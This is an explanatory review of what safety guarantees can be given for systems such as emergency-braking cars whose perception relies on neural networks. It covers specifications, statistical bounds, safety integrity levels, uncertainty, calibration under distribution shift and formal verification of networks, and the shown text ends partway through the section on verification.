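# What guarantees can be achieved for safety-critical systems that contain learned models

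## What counts as a guarantee for a system that contains a learned model?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, such as an aircraft, car, nuclear plant or medical device. Software has controlled such systems for decades, and industry and regulators have developed strict procedures for checking it before use. Many newer systems also contain a learning-enabled component, a part whose behaviour comes from data instead of a programmer's instructions. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters that a training procedure adjusts until the function reproduces a set of examples. The established checks do not apply to such components, and there is no agreement on what could replace them.

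One example is a car with a forward-facing camera. Its only learned part is a neural network, the pedestrian detector. Ten times a second, the detector takes the newest image and outputs the position of every pedestrian it finds. A conventional program, the emergency-braking controller, reads these positions and applies the brakes when a collision is imminent.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a system much like this one, called SMIRK, in an industry-grade simulator. Their car also has a radar, and the detector examines an image only when the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision. They deliberately kept the conditions easy: clear daytime weather, a rural single-lane road, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, they had to deal with two hazards, and reducing one can increase the other. The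 system can miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It can also brake hard for a "ghost", a pedestrian who isn't there, which can be fatal too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. A guarantee has to cover both hazards, because a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would never miss one but would constantly risk braking for ghosts.

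### How engineers assure ordinary software

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which lists what can go wrong, with causes and consequences. They then do a risk assessment, ranking the hazards by likelihood and severity, and choose a safeguard for each. They turn the safeguards into safety requirements, refine those into a design and then into code, and check the result against the requirements. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the full process in eight steps, ending with maintenance, monitoring and certification.

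Every step after the requirements depends on a specification, a precise statement of what the component must do. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper by Goodloe from NASA's Langley Research Center, gives the usual form: if condition ψ holds when the system S starts running, then S finishes in a state where condition φ holds. For the braking controller, ψ could be "the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path, less than four seconds from collision" and φ could be "the controller has commanded full braking". Goodloe calls a requirement that engineers can refine into this form an actionable specification.

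With φ written down, a tester can work out the right answer for any input and compare it with the program's output. A reviewer can trace each piece of code back to the requirement it serves. A proof tool can try to show that no input satisfying ψ makes the program violate φ. Testers can also measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the program. For the most critical aircraft software, the DO-178C guidelines call for tests in which every decision, and every condition inside a decision, takes each possible outcome.

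### The missing specification

None of this can start for the detector, because nobody can write a specification that states which images show a pedestrian. The input is an array of pixels, 752 by 480 in SMIRK's camera, and even at one byte per pixel the number of possible images has more than 860,000 digits. If somebody could write the specification, there would be little reason to train a network. Goodloe points out that an engineer may have many gigabytes of labelled bird photographs and still have no obvious way to specify what a hummingbird is. The National Academies raise the same problem for a car in an image.

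The data serve as the specification for a learned model. For a pedestrian detector, engineers collect images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and an output counts as correct if it agrees with the marks. The National Academies point out that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on a smoothness assumption, which is that an image between two training images should get an answer between their labels. Neural networks often violate this assumption, because changes to an image that no person would notice can flip the output. Testing is also harder, because testers cannot compute the right answer for a new image and need a person to label it. Coverage loses most of its value as a measure of testing, because testers can easily find inputs that activate every neuron in a network and, as Goodloe notes, learn little by doing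 so.

Researchers have found partial substitutes. The most studied is local robustness, which requires that small changes to one particular image x₀ leave the network's output N unchanged:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r, N(x) = N(x₀)

The formula is precise enough for a proof tool, and Goodloe suspects that verification research keeps returning to the same few properties because few others are actionable. But the formula requires only that the answer stay the same, so a perfectly robust detector that misses the pedestrian in x₀ also misses that pedestrian in every neighbouring image.

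Engineers can also set numerical limits on a model's errors. Borg and colleagues require the detector to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, produce at most one false detection per thousand images, and place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends tying every such target to explicit operating conditions, including degraded camera sensors, so that testers can check it separately under each set of conditions. A requirement like this limits how often the detector may be wrong but doesn't define what a pedestrian looks like, so testers still rely on labelled data for that.

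Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a "perception contract" M that doesn't require describing images. It assigns to each true state x of the car (its distance to the vehicle ahead, for instance) a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs. The contract must satisfy two conditions. Correctness means that if the car is in a safe set of states R and the perception output lies in M(x), the controller keeps the car in R. Conformance means that the real perception module's output lies in M(x) for every state in R and every environment under consideration. Engineers can prove correctness with established methods. Conformance depends on how a real network behaves in real weather, and so far researchers have checked it only against recorded inputs and outputs. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios, the uncorrected perception led to a safety violation.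 A correction derived from such a contract prevented the violation in 33 of them, and Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 to imperfect conformance.

Some learned components can be specified. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, advises pilots which way to turn or climb. Engineers know how to build such a system conventionally, so they can state what a neural version must do. Goodloe advises concentrating on applications of this kind. But demand for machine learning is strongest in perception, where conventional methods work badly and the specification is missing.

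### Deterministic, probabilistic and statistical guarantees

A deterministic guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, rather than with some probability. For the braking controller, the property could be that the car stops in time at every speed up to 70 km/h and for every reported pedestrian at least 50 metres ahead. For the detector, it could be that every image within distance r of a given photograph gets the output "pedestrian". The guarantee applies to the real car only if the stated set contains the inputs the car will meet and the mathematical model of the network, brakes and road matches the real ones. If the model leaves out ice, the car can still hit a pedestrian on an icy road, even though the proof is valid.

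A probabilistic guarantee is a proof, from a stated probability model, that the chance of failure is at most some number. Suppose the model says that the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 7% of images, independently from one image to the next. Then the chance that it misses the pedestrian in all ten images of a given second is 0.07¹⁰, about three in a trillion. The arithmetic is correct, but the independence assumption is unrealistic, because a detector that misses somebody in dark clothing will probably miss the same person a tenth of a second later.

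A statistical guarantee does without the assumption that anybody knows the 7%. Testers draw a sample of images, count the errors and infer a bound, using a method that is itself allowed to go wrong now and then:

P(err ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here err is the true but unknown probability that the detector gives a wrong output on an image it meets in use, and ε is the upper bound on err that the testers report. The probability P is over the random draw of test images, and δ is the largest acceptable chance that the draw leads to a false bound. With ε = 0.07 and δ = 0.01, the testers report that the detector is wrong on at most seven images in a hundred, using a method that produces a false bound in at most one test campaign out of a hundred. δ is not the chance of a crash, and reducing it makes the testers more confident in the bound without improving the detector. The method assumes that the test images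 are drawn independently from the distribution the car will meet, that the labels are right, and that nobody changes the detector after the test.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) ranks the statistical form below the other two. That ranking is clearly right when all three forms apply to the same property, but engineers seldom have that choice. The deterministic proof about the detector covers images close to a single photograph, while the statistical bound covers everything the camera will record, so the deterministic proof isn't obviously worth more, even though its claim is stronger.

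### The operational profile

The "distribution the car will meet" has a name in software engineering: the operational profile. It gives each possible input x the probability Op(x) that x comes up in use. Bensalem and colleagues define the error of a network N with it:

err = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · Op(x)

where f(x) is the correct output and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They equate this sum with the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, which functional safety standards use: the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act.

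An error rate therefore depends on both the detector and the profile. In the simulated street crossings of *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a pedestrian detector failed systematically on children and performed worse in fog. The fog test was small, with five runs for each type of pedestrian, but a pattern like this makes a single error rate misleading. For example, a hypothetical detector might miss 2% of adults and 20% of children. On roads where one pedestrian in twenty is a child, it would miss 2.9% of pedestrians overall. Near a school, where two in five are children, it would miss 9.2%.

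Distribution shift is a difference between the operational profile and the distribution behind the training or test data. In a medical example from the National Academies, developers train an imaging system on patients at a university hospital, and a veterans' hospital then uses it. A statistical guarantee obtained at the university hospital is valid there but may not hold at the veterans' hospital.

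### One image, the model, the whole car

A bound can apply to the single image that the detector is processing now, in which case the chance of a wrong output on this image, or on slight variations of it, is at most ε. It can apply to the model, in which case the chance of a wrong output on the next image drawn from the profile is at most ε. Or it can apply to the car over time, as in "whenever a pedestrian steps into the road at least 50 metres ahead, the car stops first". Bensalem and colleagues write claims about the system in temporal logic, a notation for properties of sequences of events, and use claims about perception as building blocks. They consider the claim about the model sufficient if the detector's failures are uncorrelated with failures elsewhere in the car. If the failures may be correlated, they prefer the claim about the individual image.

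The same failure rate means different things for a learned component and for the whole system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle with a learned object detector and a tracker that retains earlier detections. A single missed detection does no harm, because the tracker drops the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. A crash follows after five more, or fourteen in a row.

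Borg and colleagues therefore add a requirement that in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. A detector that just meets their 7% limit on single-image misses would achieve this in only about 96% of runs if its misses were independent. It would need a miss rate of roughly 3% to reach 99%. If misses cluster, the single-image rate is an even less reliable guide to performance on sequences.

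### How small the numbers have to be

The *IEC 61508* standard, on which many industries base their own rules for safety-related electronics, separates what a safety function must do from how reliably it must do it. The *IEC61508 Guide* explains that the hazard analysis determines what the function must do, and the risk assessment determines how reliable it must be. The standard grades reliability in four safety integrity levels (SILs).

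| Level | Functions needed rarely: probability of failure on demand | Functions needed often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The bands belong to the second edition, published in 2010. A third should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

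Converting between the columns requires knowing how often the system is called on to act. If a car needs emergency braking once in 1,000 hours and the system fails on one such occasion in 100, a dangerous failure happens about once in 100,000 hours. The rarity of emergencies doesn't reduce the rate of ghost braking, which can happen at any moment. Ten images a second make 36,000 an hour, so a limit of one false detection per thousand images would permit 36 an hour if every image could trigger the brakes. SMIRK's radar prevents most images from doing so. Without such a check, a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would mean about 3 × 10⁻¹² per image.

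Civil aviation has the best-known target. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. "Major" failures, such as those that significantly reduce safety margins, must have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. For "hazardous" failures, which can kill or badly injure a small number of people, the limit is on the order of 10⁻⁷. "Catastrophic" failures, which cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", meaning on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less.

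The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide in the 1970s. If a tenth of them were related to aircraft systems, that made four per ten million hours, and the objective became fewer than one per ten million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft is then assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance among them gives each 10⁻⁹ per hour.

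The FAA considers a purely quantitative analysis generally insufficient because the inputs are too uncertain. It separately requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe.

### The thesis of 2023 and the opposing hope

Bensalem and colleagues argue that deterministic guarantees for systems with learned components are infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain, and that practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees are missing. They also think that existing methods of offline verification and validation (proving, testing and simulation before deployment) do not deliver what such systems need. Exact verification does not scale to networks of the size that industry uses, and testing finds faults without showing that none remain. Engineers can argue that some conventional programs are "possibly perfect", meaning that they may contain no faults at all. Bensalem and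 colleagues see no prospect of making that argument for a neural network, because its failures are too easy to find.

They think the statistical form of guarantee, P(err ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, is achievable, but only for a network combined with a runtime monitor. The monitor is a program that checks each input and warns when the network is likely to be wrong.

Bensalem and colleagues contrast their own "probabilistic" view of safety with a "binary" one. On the binary view, engineers should establish exactly where the system works and where it doesn't, and then operate it with confidence inside that boundary. Bensalem and colleagues think this may hold mainly for traditional systems with fairly simple, predictable behaviour. Anyone who wants to keep the binary view for learned systems has to hope that today's limits on network size come only from current algorithms and computers, so that verification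 will scale, and that someone will find the missing specifications, perhaps through perception contracts. Goodloe agrees that current proof tools do not scale and sees the best hope in topological data analysis, which looks for geometric regularities in large data sets that a tool could then check a network against. If both hopes came true, a manufacturer could prove before the first sale that the car, within stated conditions, stops for every pedestrian it is physically able to stop for.

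## Where does the uncertainty come from, and how much of it can be removed?

Whether anyone could prove that a car stops for every pedestrian depends partly on how much of the detector's error engineers can remove. Bensalem and colleagues divide that error into parts that belong to different stages of development. The total, err(N) for a network N, is the error rate under the operational profile, also known as the generalisation error. To divide it, they compare N with two better classifiers. One is the best network of the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers but with ideal parameter values. Call its error err(A). The other is the best classifier of any kind, with error err(B). Then

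err(N) = [err(N) − err(A)] + [err(A) − err(B)] + err(B)

A detector's error rate is the sum of its estimation error, its approximation error and the Bayes error. Suppose the detector errs on 3.0% of inputs, the best network of its architecture would err on 2.2%, and the best possible classifier would err on 0.5%. The estimation error is the difference between the first two rates, 0.8 percentage points. The approximation error is the difference between the last two, 1.7 points, and the Bayes error is the remaining 0.5.

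Engineers reduce the estimation error during training, with more data or better optimisation. In this example, that can gain at most 0.8 points. The approximation error depends on the architecture, which they choose when they construct the model. A larger architecture may reduce it but has more parameters to fit, so the estimation error can grow. Training cannot change the Bayes error. Bensalem and colleagues assign it to the start of the project and to data collection, when engineers decide what data to record and how to label them.

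The definition of err needs a repair before a Bayes error can exist at all. It counts an output as wrong if it differs from the correct output f(x). If f gives exactly one correct answer for every image, then f is itself a classifier that makes no errors, and err(B) is zero. Bensalem and colleagues say that the Bayes error is above zero when the true labels are not deterministic, for example when two people label the same image differently. So f(x) has to give way to p(y|x), the probability that y is the correct answer for image x:

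err(B) = Σₓ Op(x) · (1 − max_y p(y|x))

Suppose that 2% of images are so dark that a shape at the roadside could be a pedestrian or a shadow, and it is a pedestrian three times out of four. On these images, the best classifier always answers "pedestrian" and is wrong a quarter of the time, or on 0.5% of all images.

Engineers can directly estimate only the total of 3.0%, using a labelled sample. They cannot search all parameter values to find the 2.2%, and they do not know p(y|x) for real photographs. The decomposition helps them decide what to improve, but it is hard to base a guarantee on it.

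### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Bensalem and colleagues attribute the Bayes error to aleatoric uncertainty and the rest of the error to epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in whatever the network has to predict. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge in the model or among its makers. On the usual account, more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but nothing reduces aleatoric uncertainty. If this were right, aleatoric uncertainty would permanently limit what could be guaranteed.

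But engineers can change this limit by changing the sensor. No classifier can tell a pedestrian from a shadow if the camera records the same pixels for both. A thermal camera would remove much of the 0.5% because it can detect a person's warmth. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate both kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. However, *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) notes that an added feature separates the classes but also leaves more empty space between the data points, so epistemic uncertainty rises. The engineers would therefore have to collect thermal images. The same source of uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example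 of a coin toss, which looks random until somebody knows the complete physical state of the coin.

The usual account is also wrong to say that more data always reduces epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that some of it survives any amount of additional data of the same kind. The proof uses an artificial example. A rough real-world equivalent is a system trained only on daytime images, when an unknown fact determines what pedestrians look like at night. If daytime images carry no information about this fact, a million more of them would not change the uncertainty about the night, although a single night image could remove it. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data reduces from the kind that only data from elsewhere can reduce. If a small share η of the training images do come from the night,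 they barely reduce this uncertainty until the total number of images reaches about 1/η, or about 100,000 images if one in 100,000 is from the night.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also unreliable. A common method trains several networks from different random starting values and uses their disagreement as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Young proved that this disagreement can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty remains, or can reflect only the starting values. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which estimators of aleatoric uncertainty recognised unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic estimators designed for that task. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues blame the vocabulary, because researchers use these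 two terms for considerably more than two quantities.

Authors disagree about whether distribution shift is aleatoric or epistemic. Bensalem and colleagues list it under aleatoric uncertainty, while researchers traditionally treat the recognition of unfamiliar inputs as an epistemic problem. Young's category of uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce seems to fit best. For example, training on images of fog helps a detector work in fog, while adding more images of clear weather mostly doesn't. But we can't learn from any training set how much fog next year's customers will drive through.

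### The same network in different weather

Take a detector that errs on 2% of images in clear weather and on 20% in fog. If 5% of driving takes place in fog, the overall error is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

A large enough test with this mix of weather could correctly bound err at 3%. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a region where 30% of driving takes place in fog, the overall error is 7.4%. The network is the same and the test was sound, but the error is now more than twice the bound, because the definition of err includes the operational profile. The δ in a statistical guarantee covers an unlucky draw of test images from the old profile, not a change to a new one.

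The figures for fog are invented, and real detectors can behave differently. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Fog reduced the score by at most 3%, rain by 19 to 35%, snow by 16 to 24% and night by 50 to 63%. For pedestrians alone, the loss at night was 35 to 49%. The bad-weather images came from a different data set than the clear ones, so these losses also reflect any other differences between the two sets.

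The mean score does not show how many objects a detector misses in use, because that depends on the confidence threshold above which it reports an object. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) left a detector unchanged and set its threshold so that it was meant to miss at most 20% of objects on average. With one threshold for all kinds of bad weather, it missed 25% in fog. With a threshold set on clear days, it missed 28 to 36% at night. They could restore the 20% limit by using conformal risk control, a method based on labelled samples, to set a separate threshold for each condition. At night, however, meeting the limit produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, and a car that braked for these would be unusable. The car would also have to detect which condition it was in, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried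 did not isolate fog.

### Uncertainty outside the network

A car can hit somebody even if its detector is right about every image. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use automated emergency braking as their example and trace much of its uncertainty to sources other than the network. Sensors are noisy, and the environment adds further errors, such as lens flare in video images and false radar reflections from manhole covers. Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by ordinary means, such as adding a second sensor that fails under different conditions.

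Manufacturers have less control over other people. A pedestrian may turn round halfway across the road. Human drivers share the road with automated cars from several manufacturers, and these cars follow different norms of behaviour. Rueß and Burton point out that a single manufacturer has little or no control over the resulting traffic.

Requirements can also be incomplete. Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for a difference between what the designers intended and what they specified. Suppose the labelling instructions for a pedestrian detector omit people on scooters. A detector that misses these people still matches the labels, so testing it against those labels will not reveal the gap. Engineers can close the gap once somebody notices it.

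Uncertainty also comes from situations that nobody listed, which Rueß and Burton call "ontological" uncertainty. It limits what a proof can establish. They describe emergency braking as safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking from any state in a known safe set S leads to a state that is still in S. Even a perfect proof of this covers only the states that somebody thought to describe. The error sum has the same weakness, because a situation missing from Op adds nothing to it, however badly the detector would handle that situation.

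### Do networks know when they are likely to be wrong?

Shift would matter less if a network's confidence fell along with its accuracy, since the car could then slow down or hand over control. A network is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the outputs into bins by confidence and compute

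ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ of the n outputs fall into bin m, accₘ is the proportion of these that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer and three older image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on 97 shifted versions of it, 95 with artificial corruptions and two made up of different real photographs. On one of the real sets, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the older models rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, while the newer models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037. That fall overstates the improvement, because two errors partly cancel. The newer models are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, and shift generally makes a model more confident relative to its accuracy.

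Recalibration can improve a network's calibration on ordinary images but worsen it on corrupted ones. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out data. On ordinary images, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of one newer model from 0.094 to 0.016. But for another newer model, it raised the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two most severe levels of corruption. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a milder failure with satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images left the ECE under cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 without scaling.

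Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested a kind of shift that, unlike corruption, doesn't make the images look worse. They trained networks to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes and then showed them other subtypes of the same categories, as if a network had learned "dog" without seeing a poodle and was then shown one. The results for ResNet-50, one of their five architectures, were as follows.

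| Categories | Accuracy, familiar → new subtypes | Average confidence, familiar → new subtypes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 broad ImageNet categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% |
| 17 categories of living things | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% |
| 26 categories of man-made objects | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% |
| 25 biological orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% |

Su and colleagues also corrupted images of familiar subtypes until accuracy fell as much as it had on new subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images but only 9.9 on the new subtypes. The smaller drop is worrying for pedestrian detection, because people will appear in clothes and postures missing from the training images, even in good light. Pretraining on a large image collection and recalibrating on familiar subtypes each reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

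A low ECE can be misleading for object detectors because it averages only over the detections the network makes, leaving out the objects it misses. In the weather tests by Mahin and colleagues, one detector found 55% of pedestrians in clear daylight and 36% at night, yet its ECE improved from 0.021 to 0.014. Two of the five detectors also had poor ECE. One detector's rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and the other's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

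The same pattern appears when models predict quantities with an interval around each prediction. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared methods on seven engineering data sets. Without shift, intervals from conformal prediction, which sets their width from held-out samples, contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every data set. Under the hardest shift, no method that had to give an interval for every input maintained its target coverage. These studies support using confidence as one warning sign among several, but not as the basis for a guarantee outside the conditions in which engineers calibrated it.

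### Certificates for a bounded shift

Some certificates allow for shift in advance. They state that if the profile in use lies within a distance ρ of the profile in the test, the error is at most a certain number. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure the shift by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Their method needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works for large ones. If e is the error under the test profile, the error under the new one satisfies

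err ≤ e + 2C·√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e), where C = (1 − ρ²)·√(ρ²(2 − ρ²))

For the change from 5% to 30% fog, the squared distance is

ρ² = 1 − √(0.95 × 0.70) − √(0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 0.062

With e = 2.9%, the certificate bounds the error at about 25%. The true error is 7.4%, and it would be only 20% even if the car always drove in fog. The bound is loose because it covers every shift of this size, including one that adds probability to exactly the images the detector gets wrong. The certificate is also unnecessary here, because anyone who knows both shares of fog and the error in each kind of weather can calculate the 7.4% directly. When the shift has no such simple description, ρ must be estimated from data, which Weber and colleagues call largely an open problem.

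Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) discuss a further weakness of the Hellinger distance in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. Measures of this type reach their maximum when the new inputs lie entirely outside the old distribution, even if every image has changed only slightly. Kumar and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average change per image needed to turn the old distribution into the new one. They also randomly alter every input before the network processes it, which limits how quickly accuracy can fall as the distance grows. Their certificates for natural changes cover colour, hue, brightness and saturation, and assume that the correct label stays the same. They do not cover fog that hides distant pedestrians and leaves near ones visible.

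Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) state in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* what such certificates need. Someone must choose the radius ρ or estimate it with a stated confidence, the relation between inputs and correct answers must not change, and there must be a known limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input.

A manufacturer cannot, in general, check the first two using unlabelled images from cars already on the road. Suppose a detector sees only pedestrians and posts, recognises every clearly visible one, and calls every dim shape a post. In the test, 20% of the shapes were pedestrians. Half of the pedestrians and an eighth of the posts were dim, so the detector was wrong about 10% of all shapes. On a new road, 30% of the shapes are clearly visible pedestrians, 35% are clearly visible posts and 35% are dim. The same images could have either of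 two explanations. If pedestrians now make up 60% of the shapes and half of them are still dim, the detector is wrong about 30% of all shapes. If a dim shape is still as likely to be a post as a pedestrian, the detector is wrong about 17.5%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that this holds generally, so nobody can estimate accuracy on shifted data without assumptions about the shift. Methods that claim to do so have worked in experiments, but *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) points out that using them means assuming that whatever made them work will also hold for future shifts.

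For shifts between known conditions, engineers can use a simpler method that doesn't require measuring the distance between distributions: test the detector separately in each condition and use the worst result. If the error is 2% in clear weather and 20% in fog, the overall error cannot exceed 20%, however often each occurs. This holds as long as the error within each condition stays as measured and the car meets no other conditions.

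## How large a neural network can be formally verified?

Testing a detector separately in fog and in clear weather still relies on samples of images. Formal verification can cover every input in a stated set, so it can give a deterministic guarantee. An engineer supplies a network f, a set X of inputs and a property ψ of the output, and a program called a verifier tries to settle whether

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

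The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it rules out every counterexample, it has proved the property. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property.

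Researchers most often verify local robustness, where X contains every image within distance r of a chosen image x₀ and ψ requires the output to stay the same. Most studies measure the distance by the largest change to any single input value:

‖x − x₀‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ| ≤ r

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If these values run from 0 to 1, a radius r of 1/255 lets each one move up or down by one brightness level of an ordinary digital image. Nobody would notice the difference, but X then contains up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, different digital images. That is too many to test one by one, so a verifier has to analyse the whole set at once.

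### Why exact verification is hard

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. This function is usually the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. Verification is difficult because there are so many patterns. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have only 300 neurons each, but that gives 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

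*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) attributes the proof that this problem is NP-complete to the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

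The proof shows that a verifier could solve 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has a form like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network also outputs x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some input makes all of these outputs zero, which a verifier can check.

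This result concerns the worst case. Unless the common belief is wrong, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. When r is small, many neurons are always on or always off for the images in X, and only the others multiply the number of patterns. Even the puzzles can be manageable. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 of them with up to 100 variables each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three verifiers solved all 100 in 2025. A verifier can also avoid the worst case by giving up completeness. It then stays sound and fast but sometimes has to answer "unknown".

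### From intervals to branch and bound

The most successful verifiers start with quick, loose bounds on the output and tighten them where necessary. The quickest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, layer by layer. If a layer computes y = Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, then

lowest y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
highest y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

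where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. In other words, the lowest output combines the lowest values of inputs with positive weights and the highest values of inputs with negative weights.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin show with a small example how the interval method loses information. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second computes z = y₁ + y₂. Both y₁ and y₂ lie in [−2, 2], so the interval method puts z in [−4, 4]. But z = 2x₁, so its true range is [−2, 2]. The computed interval is twice as wide because the method treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. In fact they cannot both be 2, since y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

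A method called CROWN avoids this by expressing its bounds as linear functions of the original inputs. In the example, x₂ cancels out and CROWN gets exactly [−2, 2]. A ReLU isn't linear, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If the neuron's sum y lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the small network applies a ReLU to y₁ and to y₂ before adding them, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. The true maximum output is 2, but intervals give an upper bound of 4. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is y/2 + 1, so the output is at most (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still above 2.5, so it doesn't prove the property.

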